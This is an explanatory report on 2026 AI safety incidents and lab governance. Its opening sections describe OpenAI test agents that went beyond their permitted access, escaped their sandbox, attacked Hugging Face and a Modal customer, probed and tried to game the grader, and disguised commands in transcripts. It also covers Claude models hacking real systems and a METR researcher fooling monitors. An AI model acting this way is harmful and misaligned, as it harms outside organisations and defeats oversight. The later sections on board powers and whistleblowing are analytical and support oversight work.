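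Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so almost everything the agents did after the first four hours was unnecessary. They spent days trying to learn how the grader worked, swap the target software for an easier target and hide the evidence of cheating. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to collect information for the group.

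The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, which became a base for later attacks. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day the same agent found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack.

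Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then noted that the goal was still a solution. Another stopped because of the harm to real infrastructure, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical".

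Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intruder, reported the attack to the police and published an account on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained full administrative control of a research cluster. An alert about unusual account activity that day finally led OpenAI to stop the runs. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note on the message board.

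The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a few rows of private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed to Axios that the agents had hacked one of Modal's customers (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026), but they did not breach Modal's own platform. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

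The damage was fairly light for that much access, apparently because the agents were only trying to pass a test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security academic Alan Woodward, who says the agent had "not gone rogue" and that its way out was "to cheat, basically". He is right about the motive, but OpenAI had forbidden the agents to communicate or go online, and they did both for weeks. If a sandbox can't hold a model that is trying to improve its test score, it probably can't hold one with worse aims.

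### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI blames the test, the training and its own safeguards. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

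Training, which was supposed to make the model behave, had partly encouraged the same habits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and earned a reward for it. OpenAI later found in its records that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

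The two investigations differ slightly on the agents' motives. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, while METR and Redwood think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the grader. The second motive is more worrying, because a model that studies its grader to fool it may later do the same to a monitor. Agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always in small trials that were easy to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a separate record. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

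Besides pausing some training, OpenAI removed the software server from its research sandboxes and locked away the research model's weights. High-risk code must now run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. The company is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

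The remedy that most directly addresses the failure is a new rule that a run must stop if responders cannot rule out a false alarm within half an hour. On 27 June, responders understood the alert fairly well but let the run continue. The rule covers only the most severe alerts. The June alert was real, so if OpenAI had classed it as one of these, the rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI was still developing the tools to stop runs automatically if nobody responds. METR and Redwood did not assess any of these remedies, which their agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

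### Other escapes

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar incidents before. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that another internal model had escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. An Anthropic researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was out at lunch.

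The summer's other incidents are better documented. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, including the three the company had announced in July. The same outside firm built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

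Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and came to light in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the number of incidents, but Anthropic didn't know for about seven months that a Claude model had broken into somebody's system.

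In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported an incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had turned off the model's hacking filters and deliberately left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

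AISI's tests make it difficult to blame the incidents entirely on a misconfigured network. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic described its incidents in a letter to Congress as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation is more convincing, because a misconfigured network can explain how a model reached a real company but not why a model attacked one when AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

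### How much safeguards help

In all these tests, the models ran without some or all of the public versions' protections. The incidents therefore reveal a lot about sandboxes and training, but very little about filters or the monitoring of ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI measured what its other safeguards would have done.

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products | A new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym | Attacks can fall to less than 1% of the earlier rate |
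| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen | Runs from the incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Activity from the incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Filters against hacking | The model's answers to high-risk ExploitGym tasks | Would have flagged them as unsafe |

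These large effects suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it already had. But the figures are the company's own, some are preliminary, and they come from tests it designed after it knew what had happened. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident, but it may do less well on a different one.

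A hundredfold reduction is also less comforting when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained. The attack might well have stalled, because those seven would have had far less help. But it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the credentials, so such a company can't treat a rate of one in a hundred as zero.

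There is less evidence on whether the controls prevent misuse by people. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains an indirect measurement of refusal training. The gap between Astra's two scores on the test of biological weapons know-how implies that the model refused about 27% of the questions. The training therefore has some effect on a dangerous subject, but the scores don't measure how Astra would respond to somebody who kept rephrasing a question. Outside the test, that person would also face OpenAI's filters.

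Anthropic's evidence comes from actual use. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei writes that the company has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is good evidence that the filters stop some people, but it doesn't show how many others got through. Anthropic was also overestimating its protection during the eleven months of the classifier gap.

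A better measure would be the time and skill an expert needs to get past a safeguard, with the test repeated on each new model. METR ran a similar test of the monitors Anthropic uses on its own agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR nevertheless concluded that this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

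### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of how dangerous its models were. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and supported the new estimate with eight claims. The claims cover what the models could do without the company noticing, whether the models are misaligned, and whether the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

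In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training.

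The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain their doubts. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this on four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, but rates each line as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is legitimate if they would fail for different reasons. However, a model that could recognise a test and behave well during it might defeat several at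 once, and Anthropic lists that ability among the report's limitations. If a model did have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its argument relies heavily on the models' limited capabilities.

After Anthropic commented on a draft of the review, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved a point of method, but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had the power to redact or block the review and did neither. It later restricted its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, which is consistent with METR's criticism, though METR may not have prompted the decision.

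### More capable models

There is a reasonable case that the risk from the models of mid-2026 is low. They could find new flaws, and hundreds of them could work together, but they wrote down their intentions where a monitor could read them and interfered with each other's work by mistake. Well-built defences could also still keep them out, since even the more capable Astra had no success against a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests.

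It is much less clear that monitoring will keep working. METR's judgement that models would struggle to beat Anthropic's monitors depends on the models having to plan in writing, and Pachocki has reported that newer models can do much more without writing down their steps. The METR researcher who got past the monitors had notes that nobody was reading, and a model that could do all its planning without writing would be closer to that position.

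Test results may also become harder to trust. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or more aware that they were being tested. If they behaved better because they were more aware of the test, their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they will act elsewhere, and more capable models will presumably be better at recognising tests.

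In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted a low risk estimate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because their capabilities were limited. By November 2026, Anthropic's models were far more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, this time the risk of catastrophe from automating AI research, but with more reservations. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, the part of the argument that METR trusts most is already weakening.

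## Who inside a laboratory can block a release?

If a company's safety staff conclude from their tests that a new model is too dangerous to release, they can recommend holding it back, but at every leading laboratory executives make the first decision. The companies differ in whether anyone can reverse that decision and how likely that person would be to try.

### OpenAI's chain of command

At OpenAI, the staff who test a model send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees appointed by the company's leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he designates, can accept or reject it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end this power to override the group. That change would help less than it seems to, because the group's members would still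 work for Altman.

The Safety and Security Committee is a more serious check. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee gets its authority from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit it belongs to. OpenAI began as this non-profit in 2015, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The foundation started with about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

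OpenAI needed two state officials to accept this arrangement. Attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the restructuring, but they obtained conditions:

- The committee can require extra safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
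- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but can attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see about safety.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent. Within a year, the foundation also had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
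- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first condition gives the committee the clearest power to stop a release at any of these companies. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisers but not the committee, which doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI made these promises to officials who can take it to court, so it can't quietly drop them as it could a line in its Preparedness Framework.

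The committee is less independent than the conditions suggest. When they took effect, Kolter was the only one of its four members without a seat on the company's board. The other three were supposed to disregard profits when considering safety, which is difficult for directors who have to consider profits in their other decisions. Outsiders also don't know whether the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that its proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

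The committee also depends on employees to tell it about a problem in time. The power to block a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. The committee can demand safeguards during development too, but its part-time directors are unlikely to have understood what the agents were doing before OpenAI's own incident responders did.

### November 2023

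OpenAI's directors have already tried to use their greatest formal power, dismissing the chief executive, and it went badly. In November 2023 the non-profit's board had complete legal control of the business, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it. On 17 November four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

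Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the power to stand by its decision, but the laboratory could have lost almost all its staff. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026); of those directors, only D'Angelo stayed.

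The directors lost, although nobody legally overruled them, because carrying out their decision required the cooperation of staff who could all leave at once for a richer employer. The result might have been different if that employer had had less money than Microsoft, or if the staff had had less to gain from the share sale.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive was an imperfect test of whether a board can block a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Delaying one model is also a much smaller demand than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their boss and their shares, and few would resign over a month's wait. But if executives ignored an order to wait, the directors' last resort would be to dismiss them, and the chief executive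 the board dismissed was soon reinstated.

A board also has to know that a release is coming. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings is meant to prevent this, though it only helps if executives bring up upcoming releases there.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's structure is newer and more complicated. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed with a model that might have crossed a threshold. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but didn't need approval from either. The policy still includes a Responsible Scaling Officer. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of the company, so neither was an outside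 check on Amodei's judgement.

Anthropic's board can overrule its executives, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, and later three. They also had a right to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By early October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, one of which was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the other three directors as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and one director whom investors had chosen.

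The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect and remove their directors, but they cannot give orders about a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's stock market filing explicitly denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to work through directors such as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Those two make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

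The founders gained a separate power when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a single "Class F" share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, and buyers of ordinary shares split the rest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, left these terms unchanged. The share was to come into existence just before the offering closed, which Anthropic (2026) expected on 20 November.

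Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.7 billion for all seven. He also reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. The founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic but have a majority of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same voting majority.

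Suppose Amodei wants to release a model and the trust's directors think its safeguards are inadequate. Assume the board still has seven seats and the other two directors outside the trust's control side with him.

| Decision | Who controls it | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the model | The trust's four directors, if they vote together | The founders' three directors can only argue |
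| Replacing the chief executive | The trust's four directors | The founders' share has no vote |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders' share | The trust has no vote |
| Passing a shareholder resolution that calls for more safety audits | The founders' share | Public shareholders can't outvote it |
| Merging with another company | Both, since the board and the shareholders must approve | Either can block it |

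With every seat filled, the trust's side would win a vote on the model four to three, but if one of the trust's seats were vacant, as in early October, the vote would be tied. loops points out that under the charter at that time the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have settled a dispute about his own decision. The trust can avoid this by filling its seat, but a lot may depend on a vacancy that most people would consider routine.

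The trust's directors might also side with Amodei. The trustees could then replace them, but would first have to learn about the disagreement, understand it and find new directors, probably while a competitor was about to release something similar. The trust is much better suited to changing the company's direction over a year or two than to stopping an imminent release.

#### Can the founders overrule the trust?

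Critics have doubted the trust's power since at least 2024, when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not published. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave shareholders no such power. It allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent. loops presumes that the unpublished trust agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

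According to the October filing, Anthropic was creating another class of share for employees, which votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's power over a determined group of founders depends on whether employees side with them. OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive almost unanimously in 2023. Anthropic's might behave differently, since many joined because of its stance on safety, but the trustees would be unwise to count on it.

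If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares, so a deadlock would give outside investors control of general matters. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

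Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he describes it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support that description. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty in late October. Stubbs at least is used to judging technical evidence, but none of the four built a career in AI safety. In a dispute over whether a safeguard works, they would need advice from AI safety experts, and the obvious ones work for Anthropic.

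### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has several review bodies but has not published which one makes the final decision. The February 2025 version of its safety framework named three that might approve the company's response when a model triggers an early warning. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on the most extreme risks. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products more broadly, and the Trust and Compliance Council covers all of Google. The September 2025 version allows a general release only after the appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

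On the available evidence, no body at Google DeepMind can halt a release against the wishes of its executives. The councils that must approve safety cases can presumably refuse, but their members are employees or executives, and Google has not published any rule that would stop Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, or Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, from overruling them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority" and found no internal or external audit mechanism. The institute recommends appointing an executive risk officer, which would at least let outsiders identify a responsible person.

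Alphabet's board could in principle block a Google release, since Alphabet owns Google. But Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of Alphabet's votes. The board also oversees Google Search, YouTube and Waymo, so it is unlikely to examine individual models closely.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

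### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, and he controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. Giving the board that power would change little as long as Zuckerberg can choose the directors.

Elon Musk has similar control of xAI through SpaceX, which gave him shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. The reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

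A founder with this much control can also stop a release immediately, without persuading anyone. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, so there is some reason to hope he would, although his company's record gives that hope little support. Nobody at either company could make him or Zuckerberg stop a release.

### The Index's grades for governance

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

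Only one of the domain's four indicators concerns a company's structure and mandate, so these grades are not a ranking of who can block a release. The other three indicators concern whistleblowing, as do most of the reasons the reviewers gave. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to have published a whistleblowing policy. Reports of retaliation or suppressed dissent counted against OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate".

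The reviewers gave Anthropic a B before it disclosed the terms of its founders' share. They might have given it the same grade had they known the terms, since the trust kept its majority of the board. OpenAI got a lower grade, although its written rule for stopping a release is stronger than Anthropic's.

### Do these structures protect safety or founders?

Anthropic defends its arrangement by arguing that ordinary shareholders would press it to put profit first. It writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust helps align its governance with its mission, and in its October filing it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument deserves serious attention from anyone who wants a laboratory to be able to give up revenue for safety, because a company valued at more than a trillion dollars has many owners who would prefer that it keep the revenue.

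Some evidence favours Anthropic, which announced its training delay and its pause on releases only ten days after its offering was expected to close. This went further than Mowshowitz expected, because he had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Founders who feared losing their jobs might have hesitated, but the shares rose on the news, so the founders didn't need protection from removal on that occasion.

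The other reading is that founders like control and safety is a respectable reason to ask for it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Founders of companies with no safety mission want the same insulation. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observes that the founders' votes and the trust both concentrate control at the top.

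The founders' share protects Anthropic's leaders from investors, and would do so just as well if they decided to release something reckless. The trust, however, can act against the leaders themselves. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust's control of the board exempts the company from some of Nasdaq's usual rules, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The trust still picks its own directors, but this is an odd use of a body meant to be independent of the founders.

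The founders' share mainly protects the founders. It helps safety as long as they are more cautious than their investors, which seems true of Anthropic today, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay true for the next ten years. The trust and OpenAI's committee are the only bodies at the leading laboratories that could plausibly stop a determined chief executive, and neither is known to have tried.

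Two public officials know the powers of OpenAI's committee and expect notice before OpenAI changes them. Anthropic could give its trust similar protection by publishing the full trust agreement and promising a state attorney general that it will not weaken the trust without warning. The founders would give up very little by doing this unless they expect to overrule the trust.

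## What happens when employees raise concerns?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust can act only on problems they hear about, and employees are usually the first to know. Staff use models before release, read the security alerts and see which warnings executives set aside. Outsiders rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, argues that many of the risks will be visible only to insiders.

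### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

Vox exposed the terms that month. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clause and released former staff from their promises. A threat like this can work without being carried out, and because the people who signed couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or bound by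 it.

OpenAI had already introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Employees could use it to report problems to the company, but the exit agreements barred them from going to anyone else.

The Right to Warn letter followed on 4 June. Its 13 signatories, most of whom had already left their companies, asked AI developers for four promises:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
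- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter called ordinary whistleblower protection "insufficient" because it focuses on illegal activity, and most of the risks that worried the signatories were unregulated. The signatories also wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", according to techyes.

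Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI has largely met the demand to drop such clauses. In its answers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, it told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses them, except where it and an employee agree not to disparage each other. OpenAI also published its rules for reporting problems in its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024.

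On the fourth demand, OpenAI chose the survey answer "full" when asked whether its policy protects staff who go to regulators, journalists or campaign groups after internal channels fail. But its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, and elsewhere in the survey OpenAI says its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. An employee would be unwise to rely on the "full" answer when deciding whether to talk to a reporter. The institute gave OpenAI five out of ten on this item.

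### What the policies protect

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblowing policies, but Google and Meta do not. Google describes some reporting channels in its code of conduct, and Meta publishes a summary of its policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's policy as private and limited to the company's own employees. Mistral says it has a policy but does not publish it, and Alibaba's code of ethics has a few lines on whistleblowing. The institute found nothing on the subject from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

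The institute scored each company on 29 items, based on international standards with some AI-specific additions. These are some of the items on which the leading four differ, and two on which they don't.

| Item (score out of 10) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people protected | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Anonymous reports, with a way for investigators to reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
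| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Acknowledging a report within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
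| Measuring how reports turn out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. A zero may mean only that the institute found no information. Google's scores also need some caution, because they come largely from its own survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read.

OpenAI lost points on the range of people it protects, partly because it did not list former employees, whom it used to silence through exit agreements, among those its policy shields from retaliation. But it was the only company to get full marks for telling an employee within three months what it has done about a report.

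Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under a second, unpublished policy. AIWI reports that staff can use an outside company's tool to report anonymously, and that research partners and evaluators also seem to be covered. But when Anthropic loosens the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can also narrow what staff can report under the published policy. In 2025, an employee who thought Anthropic was training a model without the required safeguards could have reported a breach. Anthropic has since dropped its general duty to stop in that situation, so the same conduct might no longer count as a breach.

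Meta is writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. This is sensible for most problems, but an employee with a concern about the chief AI officer will need another route, and Meta scored zero on providing one.

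None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring the results of their whistleblowing systems, such as how many reports staff make, how long investigations take and how often reporters suffer retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens all publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so confidentiality is a weak reason for not publishing such figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a company with no reports has no problems or has staff who don't trust the hotline. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees of AI companies do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

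Even a good policy may not be enforceable. AIWI points out that most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and that an internal policy creates no legal right unless it says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure alone doesn't show this, because if about 90% of whistleblowers first report to their employer, they would make up about 90% of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than other kinds.

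### How companies have treated critics

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but found that the company's record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement". Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed the agreement when she left and later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either. The case is not mainly about AI, but a Meta researcher deciding whether to speak about a dangerous model would surely have heard of it.

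The evidence against the other companies is more mixed. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, though it gave an unrelated reason. An engineer at Google DeepMind says the company fired him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes this. The institute also lists a case brought by a Google sales employee who said she had suffered for reporting a manager, which a judge has dismissed. The institute knew of no retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this is hard to interpret because none of them publishes a way to report concerns.

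### The dismissals of October 2026

A more serious case came four months after the Index stopped collecting evidence. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

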